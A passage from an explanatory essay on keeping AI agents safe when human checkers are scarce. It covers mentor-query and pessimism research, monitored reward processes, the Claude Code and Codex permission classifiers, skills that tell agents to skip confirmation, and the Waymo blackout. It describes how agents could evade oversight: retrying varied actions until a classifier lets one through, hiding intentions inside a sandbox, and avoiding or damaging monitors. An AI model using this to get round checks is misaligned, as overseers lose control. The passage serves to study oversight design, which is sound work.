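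KWIK also leaves open what the agent should do when it doesn't know something. Li and colleagues designed it for agents that explore. In their navigation example, the agent provisionally assumes that an unknown stretch of road has zero cost, which encourages it to try that road and find out. This is sensible for a road, but exploring a database this way could do serious damage, so there the agent should treat "I don't know" as a reason to stay away or ask someone.

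### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can query a mentor at any step to see the action she would take. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of getting through the whole run without catastrophe. It never sees the probabilities, because in real life one sees only whether a catastrophe happened.

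Their first theorem shows that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, then in the worst case any agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. For example, situations might fall into 10,000 separate regions, with the mentor's choice in one region revealing nothing about the others. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps then has to guess in at least 9,000 regions. If half the guesses are wrong, and each step taken on a wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

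The positive results need stronger assumptions. The 2025 paper extends them from avoiding catastrophe to earning a high reward as well, and assumes that:

- Advice carries over to similar situations. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a situation at distance d, the probabilities of what happens next differ from those under her own choice by at most L × d, for some constant L.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too complex. (The technical conditions are a finite VC dimension with inputs that aren't too concentrated, or a finite Littlestone dimension.)
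- The agent sees its situation fully and can measure exactly how far it is from the earlier situations it asked about.
- The mentor answers every question.

Under these conditions, if n numbers describe a situation and the run has T steps, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The exponent is below 1, so both shrink as a share of all steps. Regret here compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so an agent that ends up in Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven gets no credit for behaving well in Hell.

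In an example with n = 1, situations are numbers between 0 and 1, and the algorithm runs for 10,000 steps. At each step, an ordinary learning rule proposes an action. If the mentor chose that action in a recorded situation less than 0.01 away, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks her and does what she says. It also asks on a random tenth of the steps, so that the learning rule keeps improving. Each recorded answer covers a small stretch of the range, so after roughly a hundred answers for each action, little of the range is unfamiliar and the share of steps that need help falls. The agent will still make mistakes, but only near situations where the mentor took the same action, so each one adds little risk.

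The decline can be extremely slow. With n = 1, the share of steps with a question is about 10% in a run of 10,000 steps and 1% in a run of 100 million, ignoring constants. With n = 10, cutting the share to a tenth takes 10²² times as many steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, though starting with existing data could help a lot.

Measuring the distance between situations may be the harder problem for a coding agent. Two database columns can have similar names, sizes and access logs even though a forgotten tax job reads one of them every April. An agent that compared them by those features would treat them as close together and apply the mentor's advice about the harmless one to the other. Plaut and colleagues would answer, correctly, that a good description of the situation puts the two columns far apart, but someone has to know that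 the tax job matters to build that description.

### Assuming the worst

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) keeps a list of possible models of the world, each with a probability that it updates as it learns. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. This method doesn't need a measure of distance.

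Suppose an agent assigns 90% probability to a model in which nothing uses a database column, 8% to one in which a monthly job uses it, and 2% to others. Deleting the column is worth 1 in the first model and 0 in the second, and leaving it alone is worth 0.6 in both. An agent that averaged over the models would delete the column. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.85 would also delete it, because it considers only the first model. With β = 0.95, it considers both and leaves the column alone, because deleting is worth 0 in the worst case.

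Pessimism discourages trying anything new, so this agent has a mentor too. It lets her act when a random draw from its beliefs suggests that she could do considerably better, or when every action it could take has a worst case of zero reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that its policy eventually earns at least as much reward as hers and that the chance that it defers to her falls to zero.

They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes something that hasn't happened before, even if nobody told it what to avoid. For any such event, the agent's list includes a model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens, after which the reward is zero forever. No evidence can count against that model while the event hasn't happened. With β close enough to 1, the model probably stays among those the agent considers, so causing the event has a worst case of zero.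 If the agent initially gave this model probability w, its chance of never being the first to cause the event is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w.

With w = 0.001, a β of 0.99 guarantees nothing, while 0.99999 guarantees 99%.

The protection covers only unprecedented events, so it no longer applies to deleting columns once the mentor has deleted one herself. "Deleting a column while nobody is on duty" might still count as new, but an agent will usually give a lower initial probability to a model built around such a specific event, so β has to be even closer to 1. Computation is a larger obstacle. Nobody can run Cohen and Hutter's idealized agent except with very simple lists of models, although Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations will keep some of its caution.

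### Rewards that the agent can't see

In all these designs, help is available when the agent needs it. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest formal model of missing verification, in which the agent can't count on that help. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent whose actions change its situation and earn rewards.) At every step the environment produces a reward, and a separate process, the *monitor*, determines whether the agent sees it or gets a blank. The agent can sometimes affect the monitor, for instance by switching on a camera or waiting until the owner is home. Its goal is to maximise the sum of all rewards, including those it never sees, plus any penalty or bonus from the monitor itself. If a household robot spills water, the spill therefore counts equally against it whether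 or not the owner is home.

A small grid shows what can go wrong. A robot carries water from the start to a plant, moving one square at a time.

| Start | Rug | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Floor | Floor |

Each floor square gives a reward of −1, and reaching the plant gives 10. The robot spills water when it crosses the rug, for a reward of −10, but the camera doesn't cover the rug, so the robot sees a blank. The true total reward is −10 + 10 = 0 for the route over the rug and −3 + 10 = 7 for the route around it.

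If the robot counts a blank as zero, the rug route looks worth 10, so it soaks the rug on every trip and never learns the actual penalty. If it treats the blank as unknown, and knows only that the penalty for a step is between 0 and 10, the rug route is worth between 0 and 10. A cautious robot goes around. An optimistic robot, which explores well when rewards are visible, assumes the best and crosses the rug to find out, but it sees a blank and learns nothing. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a similar trap, in which an agent sees the value of coins only after pressing a button that also brings penalties. An optimistic agent skips the button and settles for the nearest small coin, though a larger one is available.

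Counting blanks as zero also gives the robot a reason to stay out of the camera's view, because a blank then scores better than a visible penalty. Parisi and colleagues warn against this, and against agents that damage sensors to avoid bad feedback.

Suppose the robot can extend the camera's view to the rug, which reduces its reward by 2. One monitored crossing is then worth −2, which is 9 less than the 7 it would get by going around, and afterwards the robot goes around. The robot that counts blanks as zero loses 7 on every trip, so by the second trip it has lost more than the robot that ran the experiment. But if the rug is irreplaceable, even one crossing is too many. For irreversible steps the agent needs a mentor, who gives advice before it acts, because a monitor reveals the reward only afterwards.

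Without the camera extension, this grid is what researchers call *unsolvable*. The rug route is better if the penalty for crossing the rug is less than 3 and worse if it is more, and the robot can never learn which is true. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling (2025) point out that earlier algorithms had no worst-case guarantee for such cases. Pessimism can provide one if the agent assumes that outcomes it never sees are bad.

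Another approach is to estimate hidden rewards from visible ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this on a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid. The reward is +1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for watering a wet one. A neural network learned to predict the reward from the steps where the robot could see it, and the robot used these predictions everywhere. This produced nearly optimal behaviour even in some formally unsolvable cases. Treating hidden rewards as zero, or discarding the steps where they occurred, could lead to worse policies.

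The predictions can also be wrong in situations where the robot has never had feedback. Mohammedalamen and Bowling address this by training several prediction networks and optimising for the average of the most pessimistic few. If nine networks predict +1 for watering an unfamiliar plant and one predicts −4, the average is 0.5 and the robot waters it. The average of the two lowest is −1.5, so a robot using that average leaves the plant alone. This helps only if the networks disagree, because if they all make the same mistake, the robot has no sign that its predictions are wrong.

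### Taking the mentor away

Plaut and colleagues note that a mentor may not always be available, and they leave learning without one to future work. Their proofs and the others can still be used to work out what happens if help is unavailable from midnight to eight and then returns.

| Design | If the agent can wait safely | If it has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Human blocking | Survives if the software pauses the agent | Fails at once |
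| KWIK | Answers stay accurate, but learning stops | No guidance on unknown inputs |
| Mentor queries | Survives, with some work delayed | Fails in unfamiliar situations |
| Pessimism | Survives if waiting has a worst case above zero | Fails if every action's worst case is zero |
| Monitored processes | Learning resumes when the monitor returns | No guarantee for the hours in between |

Human blocking is the most fragile because actions go through unless the person stops them, so nothing is blocked if the person leaves the room during the first 4.5 hours. Saunders and colleagues mention a safer option for some environments, where software blocks any action that may lead to a new state and a person evaluates it later. A trained Blocker can run overnight without a person, but nobody will notice if the agent finds a gap in it, as it did in Road Runner.

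For monitored processes, Parisi and colleagues' method is guaranteed to learn the best policy if the agent can try every action repeatedly and has some chance of seeing each reward. A night without a monitor only slows the learning. But the agent can't repeat an irreversible action, so the guarantee doesn't cover such actions even with the monitor on.

If the situation stays the same overnight, an agent that relies on mentor queries can hold any unfamiliar step and ask about it at eight. If it has to act before then, the best it can do is copy the nearest advice it has. With L = 1 and the nearest advice at a distance of 0.2, this can add as much as 20 percentage points of risk per step, compared with 1 point at the usual distance limit of 0.01. Over ten such steps, the chance of avoiding catastrophe could fall to 11%, instead of about 90%.

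Familiar situations also become less safe during a long absence, because the agent can no longer ask the random questions that keep its learning rule accurate. In the proof, the added risk is at most L times the maximum distance at which a situation counts as familiar, times the number of mistakes. If the agent could make twice as many mistakes while the mentor is away, halving that distance keeps the limit on added risk the same. The agent then treats fewer situations as familiar, so it does less without asking.

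Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to its mentor for two reasons, only one of which matters for safety. If it defers because the mentor might earn more reward, it can act without her and lose only some reward and learning. But if it defers because every action has a worst case of zero, all its options are tied, and without her it would choose arbitrarily. An option to wait prevents this if the worst case of waiting is above zero. However, a very pessimistic agent may treat a long wait as unprecedented, so the mentor should let it practise waiting while she is still there.

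## What deployed systems do when no checker answers

Most of the designs for safe exploration still work after the agent loses its mentor, as long as it can wait safely, but they don't specify what it does while it waits. Companies that run coding agents and robotaxis have had to decide this in advance.

A throttle on autonomy needs four parts: a signal that checkers are scarce, a set of permission levels, a fallback for when a required check is unavailable, and a condition for restoring permissions. For the company with the database, the signal could be that a request has gone unanswered for more than ten minutes. The agent would then drop to a lower permission level, where it may edit only files with backups. If it needed a check that nobody could make, it would leave the column alone, record the request for the morning and do other work. The company could restore the afternoon permissions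 once waits have stayed below five minutes for an hour. Setting this limit below ten minutes would keep the permissions from switching on and off all day when waits hover around ten minutes.

When nobody can check an action that needs a check, a system that *fails closed* doesn't take the action, and a system that *fails open* takes it anyway. A rule that lets the agent delete the column unless someone objects within an hour fails open, because the agent can delete it while the engineer is asleep. Failing closed isn't always safer, though. In a power cut, a bank vault should stay locked but a fire exit should unlock. A coding agent that does nothing usually causes little harm, while a driverless car that stops until someone answers may block an ambulance.

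### Claude Code

Claude Code has six permission modes, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, its documentation as of September 2026.

| Mode | What the agent may do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files |
| Accept edits | Read and edit files and run common file commands in the project |
| Plan | Read files and run exploratory commands that the classifier approves |
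| Auto | Almost everything, with a classifier checking the riskier actions |
| Don't ask | Only what someone approved in advance (Claude Code denies the rest) |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no checks |

The user or her company picks the mode, and it doesn't change with the time of day. In auto mode, reads and most edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that version control lets the user review those edits later. The classifier checks nearly every other action before it runs, and if it blocks one, the agent has to look for a safer way to do the job. The default block list includes production deployments and migrations, so the classifier would normally stop the column deletion, in the afternoon as well as at night, unless the user had clearly asked for it.

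If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, so auto mode fails closed. This can happen when the classifier's answer is unreadable or a separate safety check refuses the classifier's request. The user gets no notification, and the action doesn't appear in her list of recent denials, so she may not know why an overnight job is unfinished.

The classifier can also be overloaded. In May 2026 Anthropic advised users to retry after a few seconds and, if that kept failing, to continue with read-only tasks. Reads, searches and project edits still work during the outage. This is close to a throttle, since the agent continues reversible work and holds the rest. But the set of actions that need no approval stays the same, so the agent keeps editing the project at full speed even if nobody will read the edits for a week.

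If the classifier blocks an action three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the action in the prompt. Repeated disagreement between the agent and the classifier triggers the pause, but it is a poor guide to how much checking is available. A single approval is also a weak condition for restoring autonomy, because most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command.

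The limit on blocks matters because the classifier misses some bad actions, so an agent that keeps trying may eventually get one through. An early version missed 17% of 52 real actions at Anthropic in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent would succeed 43% of the time within three attempts and 98% within twenty. Those figures are probably too high, because a classifier that has blocked a command once will usually block it again, but an agent that varies its approach could come closer to them. The same version wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, so an agent doing only harmless work would reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 actions.

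Claude Code has nobody to ask when no person is present. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version that ended the whole run when it reached either limit. By September 2026, Anthropic had changed this so that the agent keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. False alarms are therefore less likely to end a long overnight job. But the run as a whole no longer fails closed, because an agent with a bad plan can keep trying variations until morning.

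"Don't ask" mode is stricter for unattended work because the agent can use only the tools that someone approved beforehand. A company could also restrict the agent when no one is available to check its work by writing a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs before an action and that can block it. For example, the hook could block every database change when the duty roster is empty.

A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as by telling the agent to wait for her review before it deploys anything. The classifier will then block deployments even if the agent decides the condition has been met. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the limit can be lost if the software condenses a long conversation and drops her message. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the settings.

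### Codex Auto-review

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (May 2026), its coding agent, Codex, runs by default in a sandbox where it can change files only in the current project and has no network access. The operating system enforces these limits, and the agent has to request approval for anything outside them. With the Auto-review setting, a second agent decides on these requests instead of the user.

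Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, who therefore had to answer 3 requests instead of 720. In tests on synthetic cases of an agent going too far, the reviewer caught 90.3%.

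Auto-review also fails closed, so an action doesn't run if the review crashes, produces an unreadable answer, or takes too long. After a timeout, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. Otherwise, the agent could mistake a slow reviewer for a refusal and give up on a good plan.

Codex interrupts the agent and ends its turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. Since the reviewer normally denies about 1% of requests, ten denials in fifty would almost never happen by chance. Claude Code has a limit of twenty blocks, counted over the whole session, so a long run of mostly good work can reach it, whereas Codex's ten-denial limit ignores denials from before the last fifty reviews.

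Codex is also stricter about restoring autonomy. A user can approve a denied action, but the approval covers only one retry of that exact action. The reviewer assesses the retry and can still refuse it.

If a company switches approval requests off for an overnight run, Auto-review has nothing to review, and the agent does what it can inside the sandbox. Its permissions then don't depend on anyone being available. But Auto-review doesn't check what happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent hiding its intentions could do harm there, or could write a request that looks harmless.

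### How users remove the limits

These fallbacks don't protect a user who has switched the checks off. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules cover any command that runs Python or another programming language, which in practice allows almost anything. Auto mode suspends these broad rules, but they apply again as soon as the user leaves it.

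OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues say constant interruptions lead people to switch to full access, write overly broad rules or approve commands they don't understand. One user had given Codex standing permission to launch a second copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals.

A stricter check can therefore stop fewer bad actions overall. Suppose a check catches 89% of the dangerous commands it sees, users skip it in a quarter of sessions, and dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions. The check then catches about 67% of all dangerous commands. If the company raises the catch rate to 95%, but the extra interruptions lead users to skip the check in another tenth of all sessions, the overall figure falls to about 62%. Some of the sessions that skip the check may run in isolated containers, where Anthropic considers the mode acceptable, so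 the 25% isn't a direct measure of risk.

Users can also unknowingly remove checks by installing instructions that someone else wrote. A *skill* is a file of instructions that an agent loads when a task matches the file's description. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, searched 1.53 million English skills from public code repositories for lines that reduce human control, such as an instruction to push code without confirmation or to add an option that skips safety checks. They labelled about 2,100 passages by hand and trained a detector to classify the rest. About one skill in seventeen contained such a line. In the hand-labelled sample, 70.1% of these lines applied unconditionally, and the rest applied only in situations such as automated tests.

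Lines that add human control were 2.7 times as common, and nearly half of them told the agent to get confirmation. But lines telling agents to keep going outnumbered lines telling them to stop by about six to one, based on the shares that Sanko and Tian report. An agent that loads one of these skills may ignore a fallback instruction to stop and ask.

Skills spread mainly by copying, and people who adapt a skill rarely change its instructions about oversight. Sanko and Tian grouped near-identical skills into families and found that 2.4% of the families with such instructions accounted for half of all copies, so correcting a few popular skills could make a large difference. Existing security scanners miss most of these instructions because they look for attacks, and "don't stop between tasks" isn't an attack. The better of two scanners caught 46% of the instructions. The language model behind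 both scanners caught 61%, with far fewer false alarms, when Sanko and Tian had it look for changes in human control.

The study examined what skills contain but didn't test how agents behave after loading them. A skill can cancel a check that exists only as an instruction to the agent. If the harness enforces the check, the skill has to get the agent to avoid it, for instance by using an option that forces a command through. Claude Code's classifier blocks commands with options that disable a safety guard, but the classifier doesn't run in bypass mode.

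### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a car may also ask remote staff to confirm that it has made the safest choice, a precaution the company introduced early in its deployment. The staff advise the car but don't take control of it (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

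At first the cars crossed most dark intersections without trouble. As the blackout lasted into the evening, the remote staff fell behind on the cars' requests. Cars waited where they were for an answer, some in the middle of an intersection. The Voice of San Francisco, which covered a March 2026 city hearing on the blackout, reports that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and that there were 1,593 stoppages of two minutes or more.

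Stopped cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. People had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars by hand. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take the cars off the road.

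Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it had suspended its service, and the cars were back in service on Sunday afternoon (Mission Local, 2025). Waymo hadn't paused sooner because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. It decided to suspend service after the utility's estimates of when power would return proved too optimistic. It then told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

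KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote operators for roughly 3,000 cars across the country. That ratio can be enough on an ordinary day because cars need help at different times. Suppose each car has a 1% chance of needing help at any moment. On average 30 cars will need it at once, and if their problems are unrelated, the number will almost never exceed 50. Suppose instead that 800 cars are in a blackout and 10% of them need help at once. Those 80 cars, plus about 22 from the rest of the fleet, bring the total to 102. The operators would fall behind even with all 70 on duty, although nearly three-quarters of the fleet is outside the blackout.

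The order in which operators answer requests can matter as much as the number they answer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. If one car has boxed in another, an operator who answers the trapped car first frees neither. Smith suggests that poor handling of the queue may have caused longer delays than the staff shortage alone would have.

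Outsiders can't work out how severe Waymo's shortage of checking was. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo's representative cited trade secrets in declining to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline at a state regulator's conference in January 2026. The company later provided the number of stoppages, but at the March hearing it still wouldn't disclose how long cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it has for each car on the road.

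### More decisive cars or an earlier stop

Waymo's main remedy was to increase its cars' autonomy rather than reduce it. It now sends them information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, said that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (quoted in Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

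Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble, because it couldn't help so many at once. Soon after the blackout, he told reporters that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure", according to Fortune. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

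Waymo's remedy makes sense if waiting for a check does more harm than the check prevents. Suppose crossing without confirmation carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100,000 crash, and a remote check prevents 80% of those crashes. The check is then worth $80. If one car waits two minutes and delays ten people whose time is worth $30 an hour, the wait costs $10, so the car should request the check. In gridlock, the same car might wait twenty minutes and delay fifty people, which costs $500 even without counting a blocked ambulance. Each car that waits also makes waiting more costly for the others.

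Waymo's evidence that its cars can do without the check is less clear. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the company says they did so without incident. The true accident rate could still be as high as about one per 2,300 crossings, at 95% confidence. Remote staff had also confirmed an unknown number of the crossings, so the record doesn't measure how well the cars do alone.

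Both remedies can be right, depending on the car's position. A car already at a dark intersection has nowhere good to wait, so it should go if it can treat the signal as a four-way stop. A car that has just dropped off its passenger can park with little disruption, and Koopman's early suspension would have kept it from reaching the intersection. The suspension would also work in other emergencies. After an earthquake, cars might stop because of rubble or cracked roads, and better information about traffic lights would not help.

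More staff would help too. Waymo told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but wouldn't say by how much. A state law gave robotaxi companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. Missy Cummings, who co-authored the aircraft simulations described earlier, argued that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

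### Fallbacks planned before contact is lost

SAE J3016, the standard for classifying automated driving, defines a fallback called the *minimal risk condition*. This is a stable, stopped state that a car reaches to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip. At level 3 of the standard, a person must be ready to take over when the car requests it. A level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help.

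Smith has argued for years that the standard should set a minimum for how safe this state must be. Without one, a company could count stopping in a lane of moving traffic as reaching this state, just like stopping in a parking space. He argues that a car belongs at level 4 if it keeps driving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't, it arguably belongs at level 3, because it still depends on a person to get it out of danger.

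Drone operators decide before take-off what the aircraft will do if it loses contact. A small drone usually records its starting point, and the pilot chooses whether it will hover, land, or climb to a set height and fly back if the radio link fails. Operators of large unmanned aircraft program a *lost-link procedure*, a route the aircraft will follow if contact fails, and share it with air traffic controllers, who can then keep other aircraft away. In the United States, an unmanned aircraft that has lost its link transmits transponder code 7400 to alert controllers. Fixed-wing aircraft can't hover, so designers can't make them wait in place until contact returns.

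Waymo's account suggests that its cars had a working link during the blackout, but an answer that comes after twenty minutes is little better than none for a car in an intersection. A robotaxi could handle a late answer the way a drone handles a lost link. If nobody replied within 30 seconds, the car would carry out a plan it had made before reaching the intersection, such as turning right and parking on a side street.

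Even a planned fallback can fail when many agents use it at once. If interference cuts the link to fifty drones that share a landing point and a return height, they will all fly to the same place at the same height. The operator can prevent this by assigning different heights and landing points in advance. Robotaxis that all turn into the same side street would have a similar problem.

### Checking capacity before a task starts

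Coding agents can also obstruct each other by waiting. An agent that is changing a database table may lock it so that no other program can write to it. If the agent then pauses to ask for approval, the table stays locked and customers can't place orders. The company should therefore consider what would happen if every agent paused at once, and have each agent release its locks and return the data to a usable state before it waits.

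Not starting the task is an easier way to avoid such a pause. Suppose an agent will replace an old database column with a new one in three steps, each taking 40 minutes and followed by an engineer's ten-minute check. The job takes two and a half hours, so if the engineer leaves at 6 p.m., the agent should start by 3:30. If it starts at 4:30, she can approve the first step but will leave before she can review the second. The database will then hold two versions of the same data overnight, and some programs may write to one while others write to the other.

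With several agents, the company has to reserve the engineer's time. If twenty agents each need a ten-minute check between five and six o'clock, she can check only six. The other fourteen should take on work whose results can wait until morning. When she returns at nine, those fourteen results will take her 140 minutes to check, so the company should release new tasks gradually, much as Waymo brought its cars back in waves.

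This kind of planning relies on a forecast of when checks will be available, which can be wrong, as the utility's estimates were in San Francisco. So the rule for starting new tasks should also depend on current wait times for checks. Waymo could have stopped accepting new rides once waits for remote help exceeded a set limit, while letting its cars finish trips already under way.

Some companies arrange overnight work so that it needs few checks before morning. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, Claude Code agents run research experiments overnight in auto mode and prepare code changes for engineers to review in the morning.

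## When the agent itself chooses whether to ask

Even a company that plans its overnight work this way needs someone to notice when a task unexpectedly needs a check. Many designs leave this to the agent, often based on a confidence figure that the agent reports. If a coding agent working at 3 a.m. finds a database column that looks unused, it can choose to delete the column without first messaging the engineer, who then won't know about the deletion in advance.

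### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this choice as a game between an agent and an overseer. The agent's behaviour is frozen, so at each step it proposes what it would normally do. A small trainable layer selects either *play* (go ahead) or *ask*, and the overseer simultaneously chooses either *trust* or *oversee*.

| | Overseer trusts | Overseer oversees |
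|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | She allows it, replaces it or shuts the agent down |

The choices are simultaneous because a person can't watch every decision as it happens, so she decides in advance how closely to watch.

In the main version, both players receive the same reward. They lose a large amount if an unsafe action goes ahead, a small amount whenever the agent asks, and another small amount whenever the overseer oversees. Suppose the agent proposes to delete a column in the afternoon and has a 10% chance of being wrong. A wrong deletion costs $1,000, a question costs $10, and a look costs $40 and always catches the mistake. The expected losses are then:

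| | Overseer trusts | Overseer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | $100 | $140 |
| Agent asks | $110 | $50 |

The best result is for the agent to ask and the overseer to look. But a question only adds $10 if she never looks, and looking only adds $40 if the agent never asks. Playing and trusting is therefore also a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing alone. Overman and Bayati prove that if safe behaviour is possible, some safe pair of policies needs the least oversight. They also rely on a known result that players who learn separately in such a game will converge to an equilibrium, but that equilibrium could be the $100 one.

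### When acting alone doesn't harm the overseer

The paper's central guarantee covers an agent that gains by playing where it used to ask. The guarantee requires a *Markov potential game*, in which the players share a function called the potential. When a player changes its own behaviour, the potential rises or falls by exactly as much as that player gains or loses. If the agent gains $10 by no longer asking, the potential rises by $10.

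The overseer's total is the potential plus a remainder that depends only on what the agent does. Overman and Bayati's *ask-burden assumption* is that this remainder doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. Under this assumption, the overseer can't be worse off, because the potential has risen.

The assumption fails if being asked is good for the engineer in itself. Suppose each question teaches her something about the database that is worth $25 to her later. When the agent stops asking, the potential rises by $10 and her remainder falls by $25, so she loses $15. This case is realistic if, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, supervising agents weakens the skills that supervision needs.

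If both players have the same reward, the guarantee holds trivially, because anything that raises the agent's total also raises the overseer's. It is harder to make sure that a real agent has that reward. Overman and Bayati also allow each player a private reward of up to κ per step on top of the shared one. The overseer can then lose at most 4κ / (1 − γ) when the agent gains by playing, where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the current one. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 200. A safety violation in their grid experiments costs 50, so a loss equal to four violations would still be within the limit.

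### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, an agent learned to cross a grid. Overman and Bayati then put lava on its usual route. The simulated overseer could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so when she intervened she picked a safe move at random. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. The share of steps on which the agent asked and the overseer looked fell from about half to about 28% by the end.

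The second experiment used 144 office and household tasks for an AI assistant. In one task, a user asks the assistant to let everyone invited to tonight's party through a smart lock, but doesn't say when their access should end. The assistant lost 3 points for each question and each look. On average, it earned about 21 points when it asked at the two risky steps, lost 32 when it never asked, and lost about 18 when it asked at every step.

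Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the overseer. On new tasks, the agent asked at about 99% of risky steps and 4% of safe ones, and the overseer's choices were similar.

No people took part, so the results don't reflect fatigue or careless approval. Acting alone on a risky step also usually had at least a 70% chance of causing harm, and the instructions told the agent to ask when a task was ambiguous or irreversible. An agent facing a 1% chance of deleting the wrong column has a much harder decision. The experiments do show that two separately trained models can learn to coordinate their questions and checks when they have the same goal.

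### When looking becomes expensive

In another version of the lava experiment, only the agent was penalized for asking (0.05) and only the overseer for looking (0.5). The agent asked on about 40% of steps and the overseer looked on about 32%, so at least a fifth of the agent's questions got no review. There were still no violations, but the grid was small and the lava didn't change during training.

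In the database example, suppose a look costs $400 at night because someone has to wake the engineer, so asking and looking together cost $410. If a wrong deletion still costs $1,000, the expected loss from playing is $100, and the agent should play. If a wrong deletion costs $30,000, as in the earlier night example, the expected loss is $3,000, and the agent should ask. This is the same trade-off as in Chow's rule.

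A designer can raise the penalty for violations during training to make up for expensive oversight. Overman and Bayati prove that the best joint policy is safe if the penalty exceeds

(cost of asking + cost of looking) / ((1 − γ) × η),

where η is the smallest chance of a violation under any unsafe policy. With both costs at 0.1, γ at 0.99 and η at 10%, a penalty above 200 is enough. If the cost of looking rises to 1, the figure is 1,100. A smaller penalty may also work, as 50 did on the grid. But an agent trained with afternoon costs will keep its afternoon habits at night unless its training also covered the night.

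The rules of the game also treat a sleeping overseer as one who trusts, so if the agent asks and she doesn't look, the action goes ahead. It would be safer to hold the action until she answers. Asking at night would then cost $10 plus $300 for the slow billing report, far less than the $3,000 expected loss from playing, so the agent should ask and wait.

This change wouldn't stop an agent that plays when it should ask, because the overseer can't override it. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what makes an agent defer when forced intervention is impractical. Software outside the model that blocks the action would remove the problem.

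### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the Oversight Game, both players know how dangerous a proposal is and how much the overseer would mind. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, drops both assumptions. The overseer privately knows her preferences, and the agent privately knows how good its proposal is. (A *contextual bandit* is a decision problem in which each round brings a new situation that doesn't depend on earlier actions.)

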